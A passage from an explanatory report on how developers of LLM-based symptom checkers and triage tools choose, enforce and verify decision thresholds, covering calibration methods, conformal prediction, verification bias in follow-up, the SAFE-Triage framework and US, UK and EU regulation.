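A developer who has chosen a threshold of 2% still has to make a chatbot follow it. The headache model gave each user a probability of a serious cause, so the developer could flag everyone above 2%. A chatbot might reply that the symptoms sound like a migraine and suggest rest, without giving a probability to compare with 2%. The developer must get a number out of the model, change its behaviour with instructions, or build a system around it.

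### Reading the probability of "yes"

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If a developer asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray shows fluid around the lungs, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token can serve as a score. Other tokens take up some of the probability, so the developer leaves them out:

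score = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.06 and "no" has 0.74. The score is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.74), or 7.5%. Always choosing the more likely token amounts to a threshold of 50%, so the model would answer "no". With a threshold of 5%, the answer would be "yes".

*Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on six image datasets covering chest X-rays, skin images, eye photographs and tissue slides. The researchers used four open models from Google, two sizes each of Gemma 3 and its medical version, MedGemma. They chose each threshold on one group of images and measured its effect on another. The table shows results for the larger MedGemma on chest X-rays.

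| Finding | Threshold | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal X-ray | 50% (default) | 0% | 100% |
| Normal X-ray | 0.5% | 94.5% | 69.6% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 50% (default) | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 7.2% | 85.0% | 79.2% |
| Medical devices | 50% (default) | 99.4% | 10.8% |
| Medical devices | 89.9% | 74.0% | 81.9% |

At the default threshold, the model called no X-rays normal, even though its scores separated normal X-rays from abnormal ones well (AUROC 0.92). For fluid around the lungs, the lower threshold raised recall by 15 points but also raised the false positive rate from 10% to 21%. Changing the threshold can't improve the scores themselves. On eye photographs of people with and without glaucoma, the model's AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance, so no threshold would have made it useful.

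Wienholt and colleagues chose the threshold for each chest finding that maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity, a criterion that Van Calster and colleagues reject because it ignores harms. The chosen threshold was below 50% for 11 of 13 findings, and Wienholt and colleagues conclude that the model is biased towards "no". But they had instructed the model to answer "no" if the image was indeterminate, which may explain part of the bias. Other developers can also set a threshold for each finding, but they should choose their own values.

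The method takes less than a tenth of a second per decision on one graphics processor. The main obstacle is that companies that sell closed models may not reveal token probabilities, although Machcha and colleagues obtained them for OpenAI's GPT models through the company's programming interface. The method may also be unsuitable for models that reason in writing before they answer, because that reasoning may push the score close to 0% or 100% before the model reaches "yes" or "no".

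### Asking for a number, or asking many times

A developer without access to token probabilities can ask the model to state a probability. Yamin and colleagues did this in their tests of emergency triage, where current models' stated probabilities ranked patients well. They left the consequences of an error out of the question so that these would not influence the estimate.

Smaller models' stated confidence is less reliable. In Wienholt and colleagues' main set of chest X-rays, MedGemma's stated probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.82 for its token scores. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tested two models with 4 and 7 billion parameters on medical questions about images. On the hardest questions, the models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

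The developer also needs a separate probability for each condition the tool must not miss, such as meningitis. If a model is 70% confident that a headache is a migraine, the other 30% could belong to tension headaches or to meningitis.

Developers can also ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the replies, and score each condition by how often it appears. If 3 of 20 replies list meningitis, its score is 15%. Yang and Liu (2025), in *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings*, drew 20 answers per question from six small models. On two sets of medical exam questions, the counts separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as token probabilities did, but neither did it well (average AUROC 0.60 to 0.63). *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that repeated sampling gave better calibrated confidence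 than asking the model to state its confidence as a number, but took more computation.

Repeated answers can agree and still be wrong. In *ALLMTS*, a study of telephone triage, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.2 ten times on each of 50 cases. On average, about 95% of the runs for a case gave the same level of urgency, but in 12 cases all ten runs were wrong. If a model consistently overlooks meningitis, meningitis will score zero however many times the developer runs the model.

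No method of measuring confidence is best in every setting. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 methods. Some that ask the model about its confidence did better on two sets of doctor-patient conversations, but they did markedly worse than token probabilities and repeated sampling on exam cases.

Ren and colleagues also point out that a diagnosis can fit everything a patient has said and still be unreliable if the patient has said little. Their method, MedConf, looks up the typical symptoms of the proposed disease and checks whether the patient has reported, contradicted or not mentioned each one. On synthetic patients, its AUROC with one model was 0.13 higher than the average of the other methods. The symptoms the patient hasn't mentioned are also natural ones to ask about next.

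### Correcting the numbers with local cases

A developer can correct poorly calibrated scores using past cases with known outcomes. Suppose a model gave some users with headaches a 30% chance of a serious cause, but only 6% of them had one. Recalibration would replace 30% with 6%, and replace every other score with the rate observed among the users who received it.

Yamin and colleagues propose a simpler method that leaves the scores unchanged. The developer tries each possible cut-off on the reviewed cases and keeps the one with the lowest weighted total of misses and false alarms. If a miss counts as much as 49 false alarms, the best cut-off might be a stated probability of 15%, even though the threshold calculated from the harms is 2%. The cut-off is valid only while the relation between scores and outcomes holds, so the developer should recheck it whenever the model, the prompt or the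 users change.

Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital could set the operating point using a modest sample of its own cases, but this is optimistic for rare illnesses. A random sample of 1,000 users with headaches would include about ten with a serious cause. If the tool caught nine of them, its true recall could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Wienholt and colleagues had no fractures among the 234 chest X-rays they used to set thresholds for one dataset, so they could not set a threshold for fractures. A developer can add serious cases from elsewhere, but must weight them down to match their real prevalence before choosing a cut-off.

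### Telling the model what errors cost

The easiest method is to put the ratio of harms in the prompt. In one prompt, Yamin and colleagues set the harm of a missed emergency at 10 and that of an unnecessary visit at 1, and told the model to choose the option with the lower expected harm. They tried seven ratios, from 100:1 to 1:100, with six models at three reasoning settings each. They then worked out which ratio best explained each model's decisions.

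GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models did so when they could reason first, but otherwise hardly responded. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction, but less than the ratios required. Stating the probability threshold instead of the costs had similar effects.

Liu and colleagues found much less reliable behaviour in their study of diabetes risk. Four older open models had to answer "high" or "low" without reasoning first. The researchers told the models how bad a miss was relative to a false alarm, using 11 ratios from 20:1 to 1:20, and worded the instruction in three ways, which made 12 combinations of model and wording. A model should lean more towards "high" as a miss becomes worse relative to a false alarm.

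Only 2 of the 12 combinations passed this test when the penalty rose from 2 to 20. Both paired a larger model with the original wording, and the same models failed when the researchers rephrased the instruction. In most of the failures, the model shifted in the same direction whichever error's penalty rose, so it was responding to the number's size, not its meaning. With one wording, a model leaned more towards "low" as the prompt described a missed diagnosis as more serious.

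The two studies used different tasks as well as different models, so newer models and reasoning may not fully explain why their results differ. A developer can't assume that an instruction will work because it worked for another model, or even because a differently worded version worked for the same model.

Changing a model's internal activity directly has worked less well than giving it instructions. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) suppressed the concepts that a small model associated with medical hazards. This corrected 17 of the 85 hazards the model had missed but lost 25 of the 47 it had detected, so recall fell from 36% to 30%. Suppressing random concepts instead corrected 26 misses and lost 29 detections.

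### Vague instructions and "do not miss"

The same general instruction can shift different models' operating points in opposite directions. Hua and colleagues used the CARE-BENCH test to measure the effect of a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The table shows how often models failed to recommend a doctor to patients who needed one, and how often they recommended one when the patient didn't need one or the model should have asked for more information.

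| | Missed care, before → after | Unnecessary care, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 47% → 8% | 16% → 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29% → 5% | 34% → 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23% → 5% | 43% → 57% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6% → 18% | 62% → 35% |

The first three models missed fewer patients and raised more false alarms, as they would with a lower threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed more patients and raised fewer false alarms. Its F1 after the instruction, averaged over the four kinds of advice, was the highest of the 11 models, so a developer who looked only at that score would not have noticed the increase in missed patients.

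Telling a model not to miss dangerous diagnoses may raise its recall, but probably by making its lists longer. In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) found that models whose lists covered more of the dangerous conditions also tended to list more diagnoses. If only one diagnosis is correct, lengthening a list from four diagnoses to eight lowers the highest possible precision from 25% to 12.5%.

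The wording of the patient's message also affects a model's operating point. The same researchers rewrote 2,697 real patient questions as neutral clinical descriptions, leaving out the patients' worries and guesses. Given the rewritten versions, five models produced shorter and more plausible lists that covered fewer of the dangerous conditions. A developer who tidies up users' messages before passing them to a model could therefore lower its recall by accident.

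### Returning a set of diagnoses

Conformal prediction is a method for choosing how many diagnoses to list. The developer sets a coverage target, such as 90%, and the method adjusts the length of each patient's list so that the lists include the true condition for at least that share of patients.

Suppose a developer has 19 past headache cases with known diagnoses.

1. For each case, the developer records the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis.
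2. The developer sorts the 19 probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 18th, which is 8% in this example.
3. For each new patient, the tool lists every condition with a probability of at least 8%.

A new patient of the same kind is equally likely to fall into any of the 20 positions in the ranking, and the list includes the true diagnosis if the patient falls into one of the first 18. Coverage is therefore at least 18/20, or 90%, even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated.

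| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Migraine | **62%** | **40%** |
| Tension headache | **20%** | **15%** |
| Sinusitis | **9%** | 0% |
| Bleeding around the brain | 5% | **25%** |
| Meningitis | 4% | **12%** |
| Torn neck artery | 0% | **8%** |

The tool would list the conditions in bold. Patient B, whose symptoms are more ambiguous, gets five diagnoses. Patient A gets three, which don't include bleeding around the brain or meningitis.

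The guarantee is an average over patients like those in the calibration set, so a tool can meet it and still miss a rare disease every time. Among the 10,000 headache users, the lists could include the true condition for 9,000 of the 9,900 people without a serious cause and for none of the 100 with one, and coverage would still be 90%. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), the lists for skin images met the overall target, but they included the true diagnosis more often than required for harmless moles and less often than required for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B had a coverage target of 90% but reached 83% on questions about infectious diseases.

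A developer can instead calculate a separate cut-off for each disease, using only patients who have it. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) did this with targets of 90% for Parkinson's disease and 95% for atypical parkinsonian disorders. Each target is a minimum average recall for that disease, so a developer worried about missing meningitis could set one for meningitis.

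Finding enough cases is difficult. A 95% target needs at least 19 patients with the disease, and a 99% target needs at least 99. With fewer, a developer can keep the guarantee only by having the model list the disease for everyone. If one in 500 users with a headache had meningitis, a developer would need about 50,000 such users to find 99 cases.

*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that a small calibration set can also, by chance, give coverage well below the target, because the guarantee averages over all the sets a developer might have drawn. With 19 cases and a 90% target, about one set in 20 would give a true coverage of 77% or less.

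If a developer builds the list from repeated open-ended replies, the true disease may not appear in any of them, which also limits the coverage the developer can promise. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate this limit from the calibration cases. If the true disease is absent from every reply in 8 of 99 cases, the developer can't promise more than about 92% coverage.

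### Adding checks, questions and models

A developer can add a separate check that looks only for danger signs, such as a sudden onset or a stiff neck, and warn the user if either the check or the main model flags the message. Suppose the check alone finds 50 of the 100 seriously ill headache users and wrongly flags 200 others. If its errors were unrelated to the headache tool's, the two together would find 80 of the seriously ill users instead of 60, and false positives would rise from 140 to about 337. The real gain would probably be smaller because both read the same message, so neither can find a danger sign if the user types only "bad headache".

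Such checks also fail in practice. ChatGPT Health's crisis banner failed in most of the suicide scenarios, and added rules did not help in Heerschap and colleagues' comparison of triage tools. A small model may also be a poor choice for the check. *Interpretability without actionability* tested two models, with about 7 and 8 billion parameters, that detected only 45% and 35% of hazards.

Follow-up questions can improve both precision and recall, but Hua and colleagues' short instruction did not reliably make models ask them. A developer can instead program the tool to ask the most important questions. For example, it can ask every user with a headache how quickly it began before the model gives any advice.

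Combining several models can favour either recall or precision, depending on the rule for combining their warnings. Suppose each of three models warns 60% of seriously ill users and 5% of the others, and their errors are unrelated.

| Warn the user if | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any model warns | 94% | 14% |
| At least two warn | 65% | 0.7% |
| All three warn | 22% | 0.01% |

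Real models share many errors, so the benefits would be smaller. Li, Sanchez and colleagues used a majority rule to build reference lists, keeping a diagnosis if at least two of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 proposed it. Two clinicians checked the lists of dangerous conditions for 50 questions. Both found something to remove in one list (2%) and something to add in ten (20%), though they rarely agreed on which condition was missing. The majority rule therefore seems to have favoured precision, but the prompt may also explain the omissions, since it encouraged the models to name only one to three dangerous conditions.

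### Making the model follow a guideline

Nurses who give advice by telephone often use written guidelines that list questions in order of urgency. Janiszewski and colleagues built ALLMTS, a system that makes a language model work through the same questions.

The model reads a nurse's notes of the call and picks out the patient's age, sex and main complaint. It then selects one of 314 guidelines and answers each of its questions with yes or no. A fixed rule, not the model, then finds the most urgent question with a "yes" and gives the advice attached to it. A clinician can see which question led to the advice.

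The researchers compared ALLMTS with other ways of using the same model, GPT-5.2, on 566 written cases with 14 possible kinds of advice.

| | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLMTS | 95% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 with the selected guideline in its prompt | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 with web search | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 47% | 10% | 44% |

Both kinds of error fell, which moving a threshold could not have done. Most of the improvement came from giving the model the right guideline, since adding the guideline's text to the prompt was enough to raise accuracy to 90%.

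However, the test strongly favoured ALLMTS. The publisher of the guidelines produced the cases and designed each one to test a particular guideline question. A language model drafted them, nurses edited them, and five expert nurses validated them. The results therefore show that ALLMTS can follow the guidelines when the notes contain the necessary facts, but not that it would give the right advice to patients in general. The researchers' company is also a software partner of the publisher.

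On two sets of cases from other researchers, ALLMTS was right only 41% and 58% of the time. Clinical experts judged that these cases lacked details a nurse would have asked about. Messages from people at home often lack such details too, and ALLMTS treats anything the notes don't mention as absent. If a user with a brain bleed didn't mention that the headache came on suddenly, the system would answer "no" to a question about sudden onset and could give less urgent advice. The researchers are developing a version that can answer "unknown" and ask the caller.

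### What each method needs

Developers building a tool on a closed model can start by asking the model for the probability of each dangerous condition, then use reviewed cases to choose a cut-off for each. This requires only the model's text output, and developers can inspect and change the cut-offs. If the model often fails to give higher probabilities to people who have a condition than to people who don't, developers need a method that improves this ranking.

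| Method | What it needs | Running cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-probability score | Token probabilities, labelled cases | Very low | Moves the threshold |
| Stated probability | Labelled cases | Low | Moves the threshold |
| Repeated sampling | Labelled cases | High, about 20 replies per question | Moves the threshold |
| Recalibration | Scores, labelled local cases | Almost none | Corrects probabilities, so that a chosen threshold has its intended meaning |
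| Cost instructions | Labelled cases to check the effect | Low, or higher with reasoning | Moves the threshold, sometimes the wrong way |
| Conformal prediction | Scores, labelled cases of each important disease | Same as the scores | Sets the threshold to reach a coverage target |
| Danger-sign check | Rules or a second model, labelled cases | Low | Lowers the threshold, and improves discrimination if it finds signs the model overlooks |
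| Follow-up questions | The user's time | A longer conversation | Improves discrimination |
| Several models | Access to each model | One reply per model | Moves the threshold, and improves discrimination if the models make different errors |
| Guideline-driven triage | Guidelines, detailed notes | Many short answers per patient | Improves discrimination where the guidelines apply, with thresholds set by their authors |

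## How can anyone tell what a tool in use is missing?

Most methods for setting an operating point need cases with known outcomes. Once a tool is in use, the outcomes that reach its developer come mainly from people it warned. Someone warned about a headache goes to hospital, where a scan shows whether the warning was right. Someone it reassures usually stays at home. If that person turns out to have a brain bleed, the hospital may never learn that they had used the tool.

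### Verification bias

Suppose doctors examine all 200 headache users the tool flagged and none of the other 9,800. They find 60 serious causes and 140 false alarms, so the developer correctly calculates a precision of 30%. They don't find the 40 serious causes the tool missed, because those users weren't examined. The tool flagged every serious case the doctors know about, so its recall looks like 100% instead of 60%.

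*Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that leaving out people whom nobody checked makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. Researchers call this verification bias. The table shows how the headache tool's results would change if doctors also checked some of the people it did not flag.

| Reassured users checked | Misses found | Apparent recall | Apparent specificity |
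|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| A random 980 | 4 | 94% | 87% |
| All 9,800 | 40 | 60% | 98.6% |

Prostate cancer screening has the same problem. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a certain level, so they know little about cancer in men below it, according to *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. A common correction, proposed by Begg and Greenes, takes the rate of disease among people with negative results who were checked and applies it to those who were not. In the middle row of the table, this would raise the number of misses from 4 to 40 and give the correct recall.

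The correction is unreliable when the check finds few misses. If doctors checked a random 98 reassured users, they would find no misses about two times in three, and the corrected recall would be 100%. If they found one, the correction would scale it up to 100 misses, giving a recall of 37.5%. No result would be close to the true 60%. The correction also assumes that the reassured users who get checked are like the rest. In practice, many seek care because they are getting worse, so the corrected recall would be too low.

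A related error occurs when people with negative results get a weaker check. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had the definitive X-ray test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of a clot. A symptom-checker developer who treats every user who doesn't complain as healthy is relying on a much cruder version of the same check.

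### How many cases it takes

If a tool misses a share m of the people with a condition, the chance that it misses none of n cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/m. A developer who finds no misses in n confirmed cases can therefore be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 3/n.

| Miss rate to rule out | Confirmed cases, with no misses | Users needed at 1% prevalence | Users needed if 1 in 500 has the condition |
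|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| 5% | 60 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 30,000 | 150,000 |

The developer must know the outcome for all of these users, including those the tool reassured. If the tool misses one case, ruling out a 5% miss rate takes about 95 cases instead of 60. A tool that misses only 1% of cases has a 45% chance of missing at least one of 60.

Running the same case many times does not reduce the number of cases needed. Heerschap and colleagues ran four stroke cases 20 times each through two triage tools. For the tool with added rules, the most frequent answer had the correct urgency in all four cases. But with a sample of only four cases, a tool that got up to 53% of such cases wrong could plausibly have done as well.

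### Looking for the people it reassured

The most direct way to find out is to contact a random sample of reassured users a few weeks later and ask what happened. If the headache tool's developer followed up with 1,000 of the 9,800, they would expect to find about four misses. If they found four, they could conclude only that recall was probably between 37% and 85%.

If a tool produces scores, its developer can search for missed cases more efficiently. Of the 40 people the headache tool misses, 30 are in the group with a 5% risk, so following up all 600 people in that group would find most of the misses. The developer should still sample the 9,200 people with the lowest scores, because a serious illness in that group may reveal a symptom pattern that the model doesn't recognise.

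Doctors can't justify giving lumbar punctures to thousands of people who feel well, so follow-up usually has to rely on later diagnoses. People who have died or are in hospital can't answer a follow-up message, so counting everyone who doesn't reply as healthy would hide some of the worst misses.

Linking a tool's records to hospital records can find these people even if they don't reply. This is practical for a health service that knows who its users are, but much harder for a general chatbot. Linkage also misses anyone who goes to a hospital outside the linked system, as may have happened in Cotte and colleagues' study. The developer must also decide how soon after the conversation a diagnosis has to come to count as a miss. Unlike a bleed found the next day, one found six months later probably didn't cause the headache.

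Deaths and intensive care stays are a poor substitute for diagnoses. Heerschap and colleagues decided against using them to judge triage advice, partly because a patient who rightly receives urgent advice may be treated promptly and avoid both.

Developers can also plant test cases in the live tool by regularly sending it messages based on patients with known conditions. They could test 300 cases of meningitis this way without waiting for 150,000 users. But written cases are usually clearer than real messages. In Heerschap and colleagues' tests, the language model playing the patient for one tool expressed uncertainty in only 0.8% of its replies. Planted cases are therefore better for detecting a change in recall than for estimating recall among real users.

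Whatever the method, developers should report recall separately for each dangerous condition, level of severity and patient group. Heerschap and colleagues' tool with added rules under-triaged 30% of patients overall but 49% of those with injuries. Reporting recall separately requires many more cases than reporting one overall figure. Ruling out a 5% miss rate for five conditions in each of four age groups would take at least 1,200 confirmed cases.

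### Measuring again after a change

Suppose an update makes the headache tool stricter, so that it flags only the 50 people with a 60% risk. Follow-up of flagged users would show that precision had doubled to 60%, but it would not show that missed cases had risen from 40 to 70. The only visible warning would be the drop in flagged users from 200 to 50. Developers should therefore track the share of users a tool flags and treat a sudden fall as a possible loss of recall, even when precision improves.

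A change to the prompt can have a similar effect. In Hua and colleagues' tests, one short instruction tripled the share of patients whom Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly failed to send to a doctor. Recall and precision can also change even if the software stays the same, for example when a tool that hospital patients used becomes available to people in the first hours of an illness.

Developers don't always control when the model behind their tool changes. Heerschap and colleagues had to switch one of their tools from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 for some simulations because GPT-4o was no longer available. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get medical software approved, describes its founder's proposal to rerun a fixed test every night to catch unannounced changes by a model's supplier. This would work well for planted cases,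 if the test includes enough examples of each dangerous condition.

### SAFE-Triage

Heerschap and colleagues compared their two tools to demonstrate SAFE-Triage, a framework they published in November 2026 for evaluating emergency triage tools that patients use directly. Besides the accuracy of the urgency level, it covers 13 aspects of a tool's performance in three areas:

- clinical performance, including whether the tool asked enough questions
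- communication with the patient, including clarity, medical jargon and trust
- the summary that the tool writes for a clinician

The framework combines human ratings, automated measures, grading by a language model, and simulations of rare or dangerous conditions. Two critical care doctors rated both tools from 1 to 6 on 40 cases. Both tools scored lowest on asking enough questions (5.2 for the language model alone and 4.1 for the tool with rules), a weakness that an accuracy score would not have shown.

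The simulations measured how often each tool named the true condition as its main diagnosis. Each row covers four or five cases, each run 20 times.

| Condition | Language model | Tool with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 63 of 80 | 47 of 80 |
| Heart attack | 58 of 80 | 40 of 80 |
| Blood clot in the lungs | 44 of 80 | 21 of 80 |
| Worsening myasthenia gravis (a muscle-weakening disease) | 45 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
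| Thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura (a rare clotting disorder) | 6 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Some of these failures are less serious than they look, because the clotting disorder usually takes blood tests to diagnose and a tool can send someone to hospital without naming the right disease. The tool with rules gave the correct urgency in 8 of the 12 stroke, heart attack and lung clot cases, and the language model did so in 6.

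The framework also tests consistency. The rule-based tool gave the same urgency level every time it ran on the same case, while the language model gave its most common answer in 85% of runs. But the rule-based tool was less accurate than the language model on the large set of hospital cases.

Automated grading was a poor substitute for doctors. Scores from a standard readability formula barely correlated with the doctors' ratings of clarity. GPT-5.2's grades also correlated weakly with the doctors' ratings, at about 0.19 on average. For triage advice from the tool with rules, the correlation rose from 0.31 to 0.73 when GPT-5.2 could compare the advice with versions that doctors had corrected. Developers who want a model to review conversations may therefore still need doctors to write reference answers.

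SAFE-Triage can't show how many people at home a tool would wrongly reassure. All 10,030 patients in the large comparison were admitted to hospital, and only 43 were in the two least urgent categories. The simulations included no cases of meningitis or sepsis. The doctors also knew which tool they were rating. The framework is useful for finding weaknesses before release, but developers still need to follow up real users.

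### What regulators require

Regulators in the United States, the UK and the EU have not set a general minimum sensitivity or threshold for patient-facing diagnostic software. They mainly require medical device manufacturers to show that a product is safe and works for its intended use. Whether a chatbot has to meet these requirements depends largely on whether it counts as a medical device.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software that gives recommendations directly to patients as a medical device by default, according to Team Consulting's *Regulation by design*. An exemption for some decision-support software applies only to tools for health professionals. The FDA revised its guidance on that exemption in January 2026 but announced no new policy on symptom checkers or health chatbots, as the law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision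 Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency chooses not to enforce device rules for some symptom checkers, but it is unclear which ones.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) argues that this disclaimer isn't enough, because the FDA can also infer a product's intended use from its design and known uses. The argument is stronger for ChatGPT Health, which has a medical name and can read users' health records, than for a general chatbot. Use alone would be a very broad test, since people also look up symptoms on search engines. In practice, the FDA leaves health chatbots unregulated, according to the same article.

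The FDA does review some narrower products. In June 2026, UpDoc announced clearance for what it calls the first medical device to use patient-facing language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. Innolitics describes the product as a conversation built around a fixed protocol.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It proposes judging risk by how strongly a product directs someone's actions and how much harm a wrong answer could do. According to Innolitics, advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain would rank as high risk, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not change that. Tests would check for advice that is too urgent or not urgent enough, and would compare results across patient groups. After release, companies might repeat these tests, have clinicians review samples of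 conversations and watch for changes in performance.

None of this is binding. The FDA says the paper is not even draft guidance, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that monitoring can catch failures that no earlier study would predict. That argument works well for false alarms but less well for misses. If clinicians read 500 random conversations with reassured headache users, on average about two would be misses, and the clinicians might not recognise either if the user hadn't mentioned the sudden onset. Accepting more uncertainty before release would be safer if companies also had to follow up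 people their tools had reassured.

In the UK, manufacturers register many AI products themselves as Class I, the lowest-risk category (HTN, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*). The National Commission called for a clearer definition of a medical device and more regular performance reports. It also recommended releasing new models in supervised stages, monitoring them continuously and letting the public search for safety information (*Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026) but still has to put them into practice. The MHRA, which regulates medical devices in the UK, has also opened applications for a test programme focused on monitoring after release (Health Research Authority,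 *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*, 2026).

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher, which requires an independent assessment before sale. Manufacturers must then collect performance data throughout the product's life. The EU's AI Act adds further requirements, including a statement of accuracy in the instructions, but these do not yet apply to medical devices. The device rules also depend on the manufacturer's stated purpose, so a chatbot offered for general use may fall outside them.

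### What to ask and what to publish

A clinician considering a tool should ask the vendor:

- How many confirmed cases of each dangerous condition did you test, and how many did the tool miss?
- How did you find out what happened to the people it reassured?
- Did real patients describe their own symptoms, and were they similar to mine?
- How many false alarms do you treat as being as bad as one miss, and who decided?
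- Will you repeat the tests and tell me the results when the model or its instructions change?

A developer should publish:

- the numbers of cases found, missed and wrongly flagged, by condition, severity and patient group, with the uncertainty in each rate
- the share of flagged users and the share of reassured users whose outcomes are known, and how the developer learned them
- the threshold for each kind of advice and the ratio of harms behind it
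- the model version and date of each test, with results from before and after every major change
- the dangerous conditions for which there are still too few cases to estimate recall
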